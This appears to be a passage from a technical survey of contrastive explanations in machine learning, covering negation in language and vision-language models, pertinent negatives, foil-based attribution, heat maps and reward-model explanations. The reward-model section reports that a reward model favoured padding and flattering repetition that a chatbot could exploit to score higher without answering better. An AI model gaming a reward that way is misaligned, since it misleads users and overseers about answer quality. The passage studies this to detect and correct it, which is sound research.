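This gap probably exaggerates the difficulty. "Is it not correct that …?" can sound like a request for agreement, and "yes" is then a reasonable reply to a valid inference. Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 85% of the questions with "not", against 24% of those with a prefix. Across all 29 models, accuracy was about the same for "Is it not probable that …?" as for "Is it false that …?", so the word "not" alone doesn't explain the failures. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, which may have lowered the scores further. A statement like "It is not hot today" doesn't sound rhetorical, so this experiment is less relevant to it than the other two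 are.

### Negation and images

Negation causes even more errors in models that connect text with images. CLIP and similar models turn images and captions into vectors and match those that are close together. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that such models often give "a dog" and "no dog" almost the same vector. In one test, CLIP had to choose the correct description of a photograph from four, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated what was in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was missing.

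Larger versions did no better. Two medical models asked to recognise a lung condition in X-rays lost 16 and 33 percentage points when one of the two options was a negation. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports that retraining three CLIP-type models raised their average scores on the multiple-choice test to only 36–41%.

Vision-language models that answer questions in words do better, but still not well. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 negated questions with two possible answers, and all seven model families did substantially worse than on the original questions. Performance first fell and then rose with model size. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) used the same test on newer open models with 2 or 8 billion parameters, which scored between 51% and 73%.

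Cai and colleagues also tried telling the models to drop the negation, answer the remaining question and then choose the other option. One model's accuracy fell from 51% to 30%, although this procedure should always work when there are only two options. Their own method, which has the model write a one-sentence strategy for each type of negated question, raised scores to between 54% and 79%.

### What better handling of "not" would change

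None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Training can also remove much of the weakness. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from one benchmark, requiring a larger correction where the model had been more confident. The trained model changed its answer in 97% of cases on that benchmark, up from 58%, and in 85% on five others, up from 47%. Ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well by this measure, but the model then gave the same replacement about 92% of the time within each category of the training benchmark.

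One objection to testing by negation is that the result may reflect a misread "not". That objection would not apply to a model that handled the word perfectly, but the sentence itself would still be ambiguous between mild and cold.

Anyone who wants to use the negated sentence can check it against the named alternatives. If "not hot" means "mild or cold", a sound estimate for it must lie between the estimates for a mild day and a cold one, which were 60% and 10% in the example above. An estimate of 85% would suggest that the "not" had little effect, and an estimate of 2% would suggest that the word itself lowered the estimate. A negating word may have had a similar effect in the tests with Polyjuice, where a single "no" changed most "neutral" predictions to "contradiction". But the check requires the estimates for mild and cold days, and the negated sentence adds little to those.

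In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) test whether a model's predictions agree with a written explanation of them, without using negated inputs. Suppose a model judges that a picture contradicts the sentence "The dog is asleep", and the explanation is that a cat is not a dog. Their method changes the sentence to "The cat is asleep", and the explanation passes if the model now judges that the picture supports it. The logic of the explanation would also allow a version with a negated term, but the researchers ruled this out because, they write, the training data for this task don't contain negation.

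### Features that matter because they are absent

Sometimes the absence of a feature explains a prediction. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) calls such an absence a pertinent negative, a term borrowed from medicine. Its example is a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum (coughed-up mucus) or chills. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features whose presence is enough for the prediction.

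The researchers looked for both in a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. For one image of a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have made the network classify the image as a 5. The explanation "it is a 3 because there is no line there" therefore depends on the counterfactual "had there been a line there, it would have been a 5". This counterfactual adds something absent from the input, whereas "had it not been hot" removes a condition that holds. To explain an absence, the program has to specify what would be there instead, including the position and brightness of each pixel.

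The program finds the line by searching for the best addition δ to the original image *x*₀:

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{X}/x_0}\; c\, f(x_0, \delta) + \beta \lVert \delta \rVert_1 + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + \gamma \lVert x_0 + \delta - AE(x_0 + \delta) \rVert_2^2$$

$$f(x_0, \delta) = \max\Big\{ [\text{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_{t_0} - \max_{i \neq t_0} [\text{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_i,\; -\kappa \Big\}$$

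The function *f* compares the network's score for the original class *t*₀ with its highest score for any other class, and it is lowest when the other class leads by at least κ. The β term and the squared size of δ keep the addition small and limited to a few pixels. *AE* is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the last term penalizes additions that don't look like handwriting. The constants *c*, β and γ are weights.

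This resembles the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed, except that it is untargeted and can only add to the image, because the set 𝒳/*x*₀ contains only what is missing from the original. Without that restriction, the program could also erase part of the 3, and the result would no longer explain the prediction only by what the image lacks.

The restriction requires a definition of "missing". The digits are white on a black background, so a black pixel has the value 0 and means that no stroke is present. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most prominent pixel value, such as the median or the most common one, as missing content, and any move away from it as an addition. In a photograph of a black cat on snow, white would then count as missing content and the cat as an addition. In a photograph of the same cat at night, most of the cat would count as missing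 because black would be the most prominent value.

A temperature is even harder to treat as absent, because every day has one. Zero degrees doesn't work, since 0 °C is a cold day and 0 °F is a much colder one. If absence means the most common value, as it does for colour images, the absence of heat would be a mild day in a place where most days are mild. In the kiosk model, cold scores 0 points, so a program that took zero points as absence would treat a cold day as having no temperature. If the hot, sunny day were mild instead of hot, the kiosk would stay busy, but if it were cold, the kiosk would become quiet.

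Sputum doesn't raise this difficulty, because a patient can have none. But if medical notes don't mention chills, the doctor may have asked and the patient had none, or nobody may have asked. A model that reads the notes gets a different text in each case.

### Two ways for a restaurant review not to be positive

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, measured how much this difference matters. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned, while everything else stayed the same. In a simplified example, the original review is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", with four stars out of five. The rating drops to two stars if the lobster becomes terrible, and to three if the review doesn't mention it.

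The full collection has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text and gave it an overall rating. In 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect now had the intended label, so the rewriting had worked. The researchers also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the ratings. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect stopped being positive:

| Aspect | People's rating, now negative | People's rating, now unmentioned | BERT's prediction, now negative | BERT's prediction, now unmentioned |
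|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | −1.84 | −1.02 | −1.90 | −0.82 |
| Service | −0.98 | −0.53 | −1.42 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | −0.93 | −0.50 | −1.27 | −0.50 |
| Noise | −0.72 | −0.47 | −0.75 | −0.23 |

"Had the review not been positive about the food" covers both a review that criticizes the food and one that doesn't mention it. BERT's prediction fell more than twice as far when the review was changed to criticize the food as when the food was left out, and more than three times as far for the same edits to service and noise. The difference between the two edits was smaller in people's ratings, but still substantial. As in the kiosk calculation, the version that leaves the information out scores between the positive and negative versions.

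Averaging the two edits into a single effect for "not positive" can distort comparisons between aspects. The collection has 898 pairs of reviews in which the food is positive in one and negative in the other, and 1,291 in which it is positive in one and unmentioned in the other. For noise, the counts are 1,145 and 260. Weighting people's ratings by these counts gives an average drop of about 1.36 stars for food and 0.67 for noise, so food seems to matter about twice as much. But the ratio is larger for each edit separately, at 2.6 when the aspect becomes negative and 2.2 when it goes unmentioned. The average understates the difference because most of the noise edits made the aspect negative, which has the larger effect, while the food edits more often removed it.

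Abraham and colleagues tested two explanation methods, CausaLM and INLP, that remove information about a concept from a model's internal representation of a text. They point out that these methods can estimate only the effect of leaving the concept unmentioned. Even a perfect estimate from either method would put BERT's response to bad food at a drop of 0.82 stars instead of 1.90.

A much simpler method did best overall. It looked for another real review with the desired combination of aspects, such as bad food with good decor and rude service, and compared the model's predictions for the two reviews. Abraham and colleagues attribute part of its advantage to its use of the intended replacement value, which the erasing methods weren't given.

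## Why a model chose one output rather than another

Suppose a language model reads "The heatwave goes on under cloudy skies. Tomorrow will be" and continues with "hot". To choose this word, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. (The units are really tokens, which can be parts of words.) "Hot" is now an output, so it is the fact, and the foil could be "sunny" or simply "not hot". If *z* is a word's logit and *p* its probability, these two foils lead to different comparisons:

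$$\log\frac{p_{\text{hot}}}{p_{\text{sunny}}} = z_{\text{hot}} - z_{\text{sunny}}$$

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{hot}}}{1-p_{\text{hot}}} = z_{\text{hot}} - \log\sum_{w \neq \text{hot}} e^{z_w}$$

To explain why a model predicted "hot" rather than "sunny" after "will be", we only need to compare two scores, but explaining why it predicted "hot" rather than "not hot" involves the entire vocabulary, including "cold", "Monday" and "of". Grammar partly explains why the model chose "hot" over all other words, because many of them can't follow "will be". Grammar doesn't help explain why it chose "hot" over "sunny", because "sunny" fits the sentence just as well.

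### Scoring input words against a foil

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that ordinary explanations of language models mix together the different reasons for a prediction. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", after which a verb takes the "-ing" form. That doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking", which also end in "-ing". The contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

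They adapted three existing methods by applying each to the difference between the model's output for the fact, *y*<sub>t</sub>, and its output for the foil, *y*<sub>f</sub>. The output *q* can be a logit or a probability, and *x*<sub>i</sub> is the list of numbers that represents the *i*-th input word:

$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

$$S^*_{GN}(x_i) = \lVert g^*(x_i) \rVert_{1} \qquad\quad S^*_{GI}(x_i) = g^*(x_i) \cdot x_i$$

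$$S^*_{E}(x_i) = \big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

The gradient *g*\* measures how the difference would respond to a small change in the input word. The gradient norm, *S*\*<sub>GN</sub>, adds up the sizes of the gradient's entries, so it shows how much a word matters but not which output it favours. Gradient times input, *S*\*<sub>GI</sub>, can be positive or negative, so it also shows which output the word favours. Erasure, *S*\*<sub>E</sub>, replaces the word with zeros (written *x*<sub>¬i</sub>) and runs the model again. This measures the effect of a real change instead of estimating it, but needs an extra run for every input word. Leaving out the foil's terms gives the ordinary version of each method.

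Some invented probabilities show how the foil changes an erasure score:

| Input | "hot" | "sunny" | "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete text | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "heatwave" erased | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| "cloudy" erased | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Without a foil, "heatwave" scores 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 and "cloudy" scores 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. With "sunny" as the foil, the score of "cloudy" rises to 0.05 − (0.10 − 0.30) = 0.25, because "cloudy" lowers "sunny" from 0.30 to 0.10. With "cold" as the foil, "cloudy" scores 0.05 again.

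### Tests on grammar and on people

To find out whether such scores identify the right words, Yin and Neubig needed cases where grammar determines the evidence. They took pairs of sentences from BLiMP, a collection in which one sentence of each pair is grammatical and the other is not. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word that rules out "herself" is "teenagers". A good explanation of "themselves rather than herself" should therefore give "teenagers" the highest score. One of their measures is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the evidence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. These are some of the results for GPT-2, with averages over all 11 types of sentence in their table of results:

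| Choice of word | Random scores | Gradient × input, no foil | Gradient × input, foil | Erasure, no foil | Erasure, foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help *herself / himself* | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Phillip was lifting this *mouse / mice* | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| … criticize this upset *child / children* | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Jeffrey *hasn't / haven't* criticized Donald | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
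| Average of 11 types | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The foil improved scores on average, but they were still only moderately better than random. It gave worse results for "this mouse", where the evidence ("this") comes immediately before the prediction. Ordinary gradient times input tends to select that position anyway, so its score of 0.98 may reflect this tendency more than any sensitivity to grammar. The result reversed when an adjective separated the two words, as in "this upset child". In general, the foil tended to help more when the evidence was further away.

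Yin and Neubig also tested whether the explanations help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning read passages with two possible next words and guessed which one GPT-2 had considered more likely. They gave 4,000 answers in total:

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input, no foil | 64.0% | 62.1% |
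| Gradient × input, foil | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, no foil | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, foil | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Using a foil raised accuracy by about one and a half percentage points, a borderline statistically significant effect (*p* = 0.05). It had a much larger effect on how useful people found the erasure scores. In their drink-driving experiment, Warren and colleagues also found a clearer effect on people's opinions than on their predictions.

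### Foils that depend on the same evidence

A vocabulary contains too many foils to examine one by one, so Yin and Neubig looked for groups. They took the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as facts and the 10,000 most frequent vocabulary items as foils. For each pair of fact and foil, they computed explanations on 500 sentences and joined the scores into one list. A clustering algorithm then grouped the foils whose lists were similar, meaning that much the same input words led the model to predict the fact instead of these foils.

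Many of the groups made linguistic sense. When the fact was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When it was "man", another contained words for inanimate things, such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass". The fact "black" had one group of colours and another of nationalities and regions, such as "Asian" and "Italian", because the word can describe a colour or a people. These groups differ from those based on similar meaning. For example, the words closest to "she" in GPT-2's word vectors include "he" and "they", which the model would need different evidence to reject.

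Some groups were less tidy. One of the groups for "five" was mostly common words like "the", "to" and "in", so it only separated numbers from everything else. Nobody has published the groups for "hot". If they follow the same pattern, "cold" and "mild" might be in one group and "sunny" and "cloudy" in another, since a model would use different evidence to rule out words for temperature and words for the sky.

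### The direction that separates two labels

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, had earlier isolated a contrast inside the network. A neural classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, **h**, and its last layer multiplies **h** by a separate list of weights, **w**, for each label. The label with the highest product wins. To compare the fact with one foil, only the difference between their weights matters:

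$$\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{fact}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{foil}}, \qquad C(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^{T}}{\mathbf{u}^{T}\mathbf{u}}\,\mathbf{h}$$

The model prefers the fact to the foil exactly when **u**<sup>T</sup>**h** is positive. The projection *C*(**h**) keeps the part of **h** that lies along **u** and discards the rest, which supports both labels equally. Jacovi and colleagues then change the input or its representation, for example by masking some words, and compare the probabilities before (*p*) and after (*q*):

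$$\delta = \frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}} + p_{\text{foil}}} - \frac{q_{\text{fact}}}{q_{\text{fact}} + q_{\text{foil}}}$$

If δ is positive, whatever they removed had favoured the fact over the foil.

They applied this to a model that predicts which of 27 occupations a short biography describes. Masking people's names and pronouns had very different effects depending on the foil. The table gives δ in percentage points, averaged over the biographies for which the model predicted each occupation:

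| Predicted occupation | Foil | Effect of names and pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | Attorney | +10.52 |
| Paralegal | Accountant | +1.17 |
| Paralegal | Composer | +0.02 |
| Physician | Professor | +0.62 |
| Physician | Nurse | −0.32 |

Only 9% of the paralegals in the data are men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. Their biographies are otherwise similar, so the model used names and pronouns to tell them apart. It hardly used them to distinguish a paralegal from a composer. For people it classified as physicians, names and pronouns on average favoured "nurse", but other evidence outweighed them. When Jacovi and colleagues removed information about gender directly from the representation, the effect was again largest for paralegal and attorney, with a δ of 0.80.

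Their other model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Such models are known to answer "follows" too readily when the second sentence reuses words from the first. Jacovi and colleagues found that this overlap favoured "follows" over "neutral", with a δ of 0.433, but hardly at all over "contradicts" (0.006). They also rewrote sentences by hand to include a negation without changing their meaning. The negation favoured "contradicts" over "follows" by 0.195 and over "neutral" by only 0.051.

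The method has two main limits. It handles only one alternative output at a time, and removing a concept from the last layer can't show whether earlier layers used it.

### When the fact is far more probable than the foil

The formula for δ divides by the combined probability of the fact and the foil, so δ is zero when masking scales both probabilities by the same factor. Suppose that masking part of a text halves the probability of "hot" from 0.50 to 0.25 and that of "sunny" from 0.02 to 0.01. The masked part favoured neither word over the other, and δ is zero because 0.50/0.52 equals 0.25/0.26. Yin and Neubig's erasure score, computed on probabilities, is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24, almost the same as the 0.25 it gives without a foil. Computing the erasure score on logits would also give zero.

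*The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) examines how models that translate speech choose between gendered forms. English "I was curious" becomes "ero curiosa" in Italian if the speaker is a woman and "ero curioso" if the speaker is a man. The researchers silenced parts of the recording and measured the change in probabilities to map which sounds led a model to choose one form over the other, called the foil. For translations into French, maps based on differences in probability had a correlation of 0.93 with maps that used no foil, while maps based on the ratio had a correlation of 0.33.

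They then silenced the parts of the input that each map ranked highest. When they removed the top 2% using the difference maps, the model produced either form of the word in fewer than 20% of cases, so these maps had highlighted sounds that the model needed to produce the word at all. When they removed the top 20% using the ratio maps, the model still produced one of the two forms in over 30% of cases. When the model still produced one of the forms, removing the top 5% changed feminine forms to masculine ones more than 70% of the time.

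The reverse change, from masculine to feminine, levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that the masculine form may be the model's default, which it uses unless something in the voice indicates a woman. If so, the sounds that are present may not explain why the model chose the masculine form rather than the feminine, and swapping the fact and the foil doesn't simply reverse the explanation.

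### Heat maps for two seabirds

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map of the regions that raised a class's score. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, start with a photograph of a black-footed albatross. A classifier gave a 73.1% probability that the bird was a northern fulmar, a similar seabird, and a 22.1% probability that it was an albatross. GradCAM, a popular heat-map method, highlights the bird for both classes, so its maps don't show why the fulmar got the higher probability.

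They explain the problem with a simple linear model. If someone raises the weight of one feature by the same amount for every class, all the scores rise together and no prediction changes. Yet an ordinary explanation will now rate that feature as more important for every class. Subtracting one class's explanation from another's cancels the increase. With more than two classes, there are several ways to choose what to subtract:

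- **Max contrast** subtracts the explanation for the highest-scoring other class, so it uses a single foil.
- **Mean contrast** subtracts the average over all other classes. With 200 species of bird, each one counts for 1/199, and the map hardly changes.
- **Weighted contrast**, their own proposal, gives more weight to more probable classes.

If φ<sup>t</sup> is the explanation for class *t* and *y*<sub>s</sub> is the logit of class *s*, the weighted version is

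$$\phi^{t}_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^{t} - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\, \phi^{s}, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{y_k}}$$

The weight α<sub>s</sub> is the class's share of the probability that the model did not assign to *t*. In the photograph, the albatross has 22.1 of the remaining 26.9 percentage points, so its weight in "not a fulmar" is 82%.

Wang and Wang prove that, for gradient methods, explaining a class's probability instead of its logit is equivalent to contrasting the class with all the alternatives, each weighted by the probability the model gives it. An explanation of a probability therefore already contrasts the class with its negation.

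To test the maps, Wang and Wang blurred every region with a negative score for a class, which should make that class more probable:

| Heat map used for blurring | Albatross | Fulmar |
|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 22.1% | 73.1% |
| Ordinary map for the albatross | 1.3% | 95.3% |
| Ordinary map for the fulmar | 4.1% | 95.2% |
| Weighted contrast for the albatross | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| Weighted contrast for the fulmar | 0.2% | 96.2% |

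The ordinary albatross map had the opposite of the intended effect. The weighted map reversed the prediction, so it had located what distinguishes the two birds for this classifier. Wang and Wang repeated the test on photographs of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars where the second most probable class had a probability above 10%. This runner-up started with about 30% of the top two classes' combined probability. Blurring everything except the regions that favoured it raised this share to 41–67% with ordinary GradCAM maps and 78–89% with weighted ones.

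Comparing with a single foil can miss something that the weighted version includes. In another photograph, the bird's head counted towards both the most probable species, a groove-billed ani, and the third most probable, a shiny cowbird. The weighted map showed that the head counted more towards the cowbird. Max contrast could not show this because it compared the ani only with the second most probable species.

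### A named foil with negated evidence

Heat maps show where the evidence is but don't describe it. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, produce sentences such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." Their program works in four steps:

1. It chooses a foil by finding the most similar image, according to a neural network, that belongs to a different species.
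2. It collects phrases that typically describe the foil, such as "black wings", from automatically written descriptions of that species.
3. A second model scores how well each phrase fits the original image, and the program picks the phrase that fits worst.
4. A grammatical rule negates the phrase and adds it to "This is not a … because".

The second model needed examples of what is missing from a picture, but people had described only what they saw. Hendricks and colleagues therefore used contraries. If someone had described a bird's eye as red, the researchers inferred that it was not black and used "black eye" as a false description. The finished program marked a feature as missing when a person had mentioned it in describing the image in 7.4% of cases, compared with 16.3% when the program chose phrases at random.

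These explanations name the alternative outcome, but they state the evidence as a negation. One example is that a white-necked raven is not a bobolink because it doesn't have a yellow nape. The raven lacks many other features, and the foil determines which one is worth mentioning. The explanation still leaves out the nape's actual colour. "Because its nape is white rather than yellow" would give both values, as Miller's explanations of the fly and the beetle do. The negation causes less trouble here than in "had it not been hot", because it describes the actual bird and anyone looking at the picture can see the white nape.

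The sentences also don't explain why the classifier made its prediction. Hendricks and colleagues write that the sentences are not meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning, and nobody tested whether changing the raven's nape to yellow would change the prediction to "bobolink".

### Why one response scored higher than another

In each of these cases the foil is a word or a label, but it can also be an entire text. Developers train chatbots with reward models, which score each response to a prompt with a single number. If one response scores higher than another, the natural question is why it scored higher than that particular response, so the lower-scoring response is the foil.

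Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, answer by editing the responses. Let *r* be the reward, *x* the prompt, *y*<sub>+</sub> the preferred response and *y*<sub>−</sub> the rejected one. An edited version *y*′ is a counterfactual if it reverses the preference:

$$r(x, y'_+) < r(x, y_-) \quad \text{or} \quad r(x, y'_-) > r(x, y_+)$$

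Each edit changes one attribute of a response, from a set the researchers chose in advance. An edit is a counterfactual if it reverses the model's preference between two responses and a semifactual if it doesn't. The method thus combines a contrast in the outcome with a change in the condition. Suppose a detailed forecast scores 5 and a curt one scores 3. If removing the friendly tone from the detailed forecast lowers its score to 4, the model still prefers it, so the edit is a semifactual. If cutting the details lowers its score to 2, the model now prefers the curt forecast, so the edit is a counterfactual.

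He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, object that attributes fixed in advance may be too coarse, and can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to include. They trained a language model to read two responses and write its own specific reasons for the difference in reward. They check each reason in both directions. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower it. Reasons that passed both checks became the preferred examples for further training. On 300 new pairs of responses, with three reasons for each, these shares passed both checks:

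| Reward model | Predefined attributes (Jiang and colleagues) | GPT-4o's reasons | Best trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 45% |

The comparison favours the new method, because He and colleagues trained it on the results of this kind of check. Jiang and colleagues designed theirs for a different goal, finding edits that reverse a preference. Even the best explainer failed at least one check more than half the time.

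The explanations did reveal some habits that a chatbot could exploit to score higher without answering better. RM-Mistral appeared to reward padding, formal wording, repeating the user's details, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. He and colleagues retrained it on examples in which the worse response had these features. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. An equal amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2, so the explanations account for only 2.5 points of the 8.5-point improvement.

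### Why a language model made a mistake

When a model makes an error, a correct output is an obvious foil. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first word where a response went wrong and explained why the model chose that word over a better one. They traced the difference between the two words' logits back through the network's layers to divide it among the input words.

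In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, began "In the land of thy golden halls" and added a comma. Scores computed with "and" as the foil showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had too little influence. In a larger version of the model, the same word counted clearly in favour of "and".

On all four benchmarks that Tan and colleagues used, the most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to relevant words. In a check of 60 errors, masking an average of fewer than two of the highest-scoring input words moved the model away from its mistake every time. But many errors in mathematics remained unexplained. For instance, when calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, the model wrote "1.4" and then the digit 0 instead of 1, an arithmetic error that no word in the problem was likely to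 explain.

Suitable foils were also hard to find. Tan and colleagues required that replacing the wrong word with the foil put the response back on course. They found no such word for about two thirds of the failures on the instruction-following benchmark and on one benchmark for AI agents. In the end, they could analyse 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. A mistake that develops over several sentences may have no single-word alternative.

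### Choosing a convenient foil

Whoever chooses the foil can choose one that makes the model look better. Suppose a company uses the occupation classifier and wants to show that names and pronouns don't affect its "paralegal" predictions. It could truthfully report that their effect on the choice between paralegal and composer is 0.02 percentage points, and leave out that their effect on the choice between paralegal and attorney is 10.5 points.

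A foil can also mislead unintentionally. "Why hot rather than sunny?" implies that "sunny" was a serious candidate, even if the model gave it a probability of one in a thousand and the runner-up was "warm". Automatic rules can pick the wrong foil too. The species whose picture looks most similar may not be the one the user had in mind, and people don't reliably choose the nearest alternative when they infer a foil.

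An explanation that names no foil may still depend on one. When Jacovi and colleagues explained their inference model's errors with and without a foil, the explanation without one usually highlighted the same words as one of the contrastive explanations. They warn that readers may assume a different foil from the one an explanation depends on.

A better response is to report several foils. For the occupation classifier, researchers can test all 26 other occupations, and attorney would then top the list for paralegals. A language model has too many possible outputs for that, but groups like those Yin and Neubig found could supply one foil each. Tan and colleagues tried three additional foils for each of 12 errors. On average, 7.5 of the ten input words that most favoured the error stayed the same when the foil changed. This gives their conclusions some support, but the foils for each error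 were all plausible corrections of it, so they differed less than "sunny" and "cold" do as foils for "hot".

Listing the results separately is better than averaging them. For the "physician" predictions, names and pronouns had an effect of +0.62 points against "professor" and −0.32 against "nurse". The plain average, +0.15, hides the fact that these effects were in opposite directions. Weighted contrast has the same drawback, although Wang and Wang point out that one can limit it to any set of classes. One could then ask "why hot rather than some other word for the weather?", which leaves out "Monday" without singling out "sunny".

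Whoever writes the explanation still chooses which foils to list, and could again choose the convenient ones. One safeguard is to set a rule before seeing any results, such as listing the three most probable other outputs plus any that the user names, and to give the probability of each. In the invented forecast, "cloudy" would then have a score of 0.25 against "sunny" and 0.05 against "cold". A reader could see that the clouds helped "hot" mainly against "sunny", which had a probability of only 0.10.

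## What different alternatives show about a decision boundary

When a model has three or more classes, the decision boundary around an input can have several parts, because several classes may border the region that contains the input. "Why hot rather than sunny?" and "Why hot rather than rainy?" are about different parts. "Why hot rather than not hot?" doesn't specify a part, so a search for the smallest change will find the nearest one. For the simplest classifiers, we can calculate the distance to each part.

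### The distance to each foil

A linear classifier gives each class *k* a score, $s_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, where $w_k$ is a list of weights and $b_k$ is a constant. It predicts the class with the highest score. Classes *a* and *b* tie wherever

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot x + (b_a - b_b) = 0$$

With two features, these points form a straight line, and the vector $w_a - w_b$ is perpendicular to it. The shortest route from *x* to the line therefore runs along that vector, and each unit of distance closes the gap between the two scores by ‖*w*<sub>a</sub> − *w*<sub>b</sub>‖. The gap starts at *s*<sub>a</sub> − *s*<sub>b</sub>, so it closes after a distance of

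$$d_{ab}(x) = \frac{s_a(x) - s_b(x)}{\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert}$$

For the model to stop predicting *a*, only one other class has to catch up. The distance to "not *a*" is therefore the smallest of these distances:

$$d_{\text{not } a}(x) = \min_{b \neq a}\, d_{ab}(x)$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) used this minimum in *DeepFool* to measure the smallest change that alters an image classifier's label. They describe the region where a linear classifier predicts *a* as a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat faces and no dents. The minimum is the distance from the input to the nearest face.

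Suppose a classifier labels days "hot", "sunny" or "rainy" from two measurements, warmth and brightness, with zero as the average of each. The weights are (1, 0) for hot, (0, 1) for sunny and (−1, −1) for rainy, and there are no constants. A day at (3, 1) scores 3 for hot, 1 for sunny and −4 for rainy, so the label is "hot". The distances are

$$d_{\text{hot, sunny}} = \frac{3 - 1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.41, \qquad d_{\text{hot, rainy}} = \frac{3 - (-4)}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 3.13$$

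and "not hot" returns 1.41. The table also gives the change needed to reach the edge of each foil's region if only one measurement may change:

| Foil | Shortest change | Distance | Warmth alone | Brightness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Warmth −1, brightness +1 | 1.41 | −2 | +2 |
| Rainy | Warmth −2.8, brightness −1.4 | 3.13 | −5 | −7 |
| Not hot | Same as for "sunny" | 1.41 | −2 | +2 |

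The day would have to be brighter to be labelled "sunny" and duller to be labelled "rainy". Someone who asked only what would make it "not hot" would learn that a brighter day could have been labelled differently, but not that a much duller day could have been as well.

The distance to "not hot" shows that no change smaller than 1.41, in any direction, can alter the prediction. The distance to a named foil does not guarantee this, because "rainy" is 3.13 away but a change half that size can turn "hot" into "sunny".

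The formula for a pair of classes can also lead to the wrong foil. For a day at (1.5, 1), it puts the nearest tie between hot and rainy at (−0.1, 0.2), which is 1.79 away. Hot and rainy both score −0.1 there, but sunny scores 0.2, so the model predicts "sunny". The nearest point of the rainy region is (0, 0), which is 1.80 away and where all three classes tie. The formula's distance is almost right, but an explainer that stopped at the pairwise tie would describe a sunny day as a rainy one. A targeted search must require the foil to beat every other class, including the original one.

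In *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, Smyth and Keane (2021) accept a candidate counterfactual only if the model gives it the intended class. Accepting any change of class would be a weaker test, because with *n* classes, any of the other *n* − 1 would pass.

The formula is only an approximation for neural networks because their boundaries curve. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current image, moves to the nearest face, and repeats this until the label changes. It usually finds very small changes but can't guarantee the smallest. In one example, it changed a photograph's label from "whale" to "turtle". The search was untargeted, so the network's geometry determined the foil, not the user.

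### How sunshine can make up for lost heat

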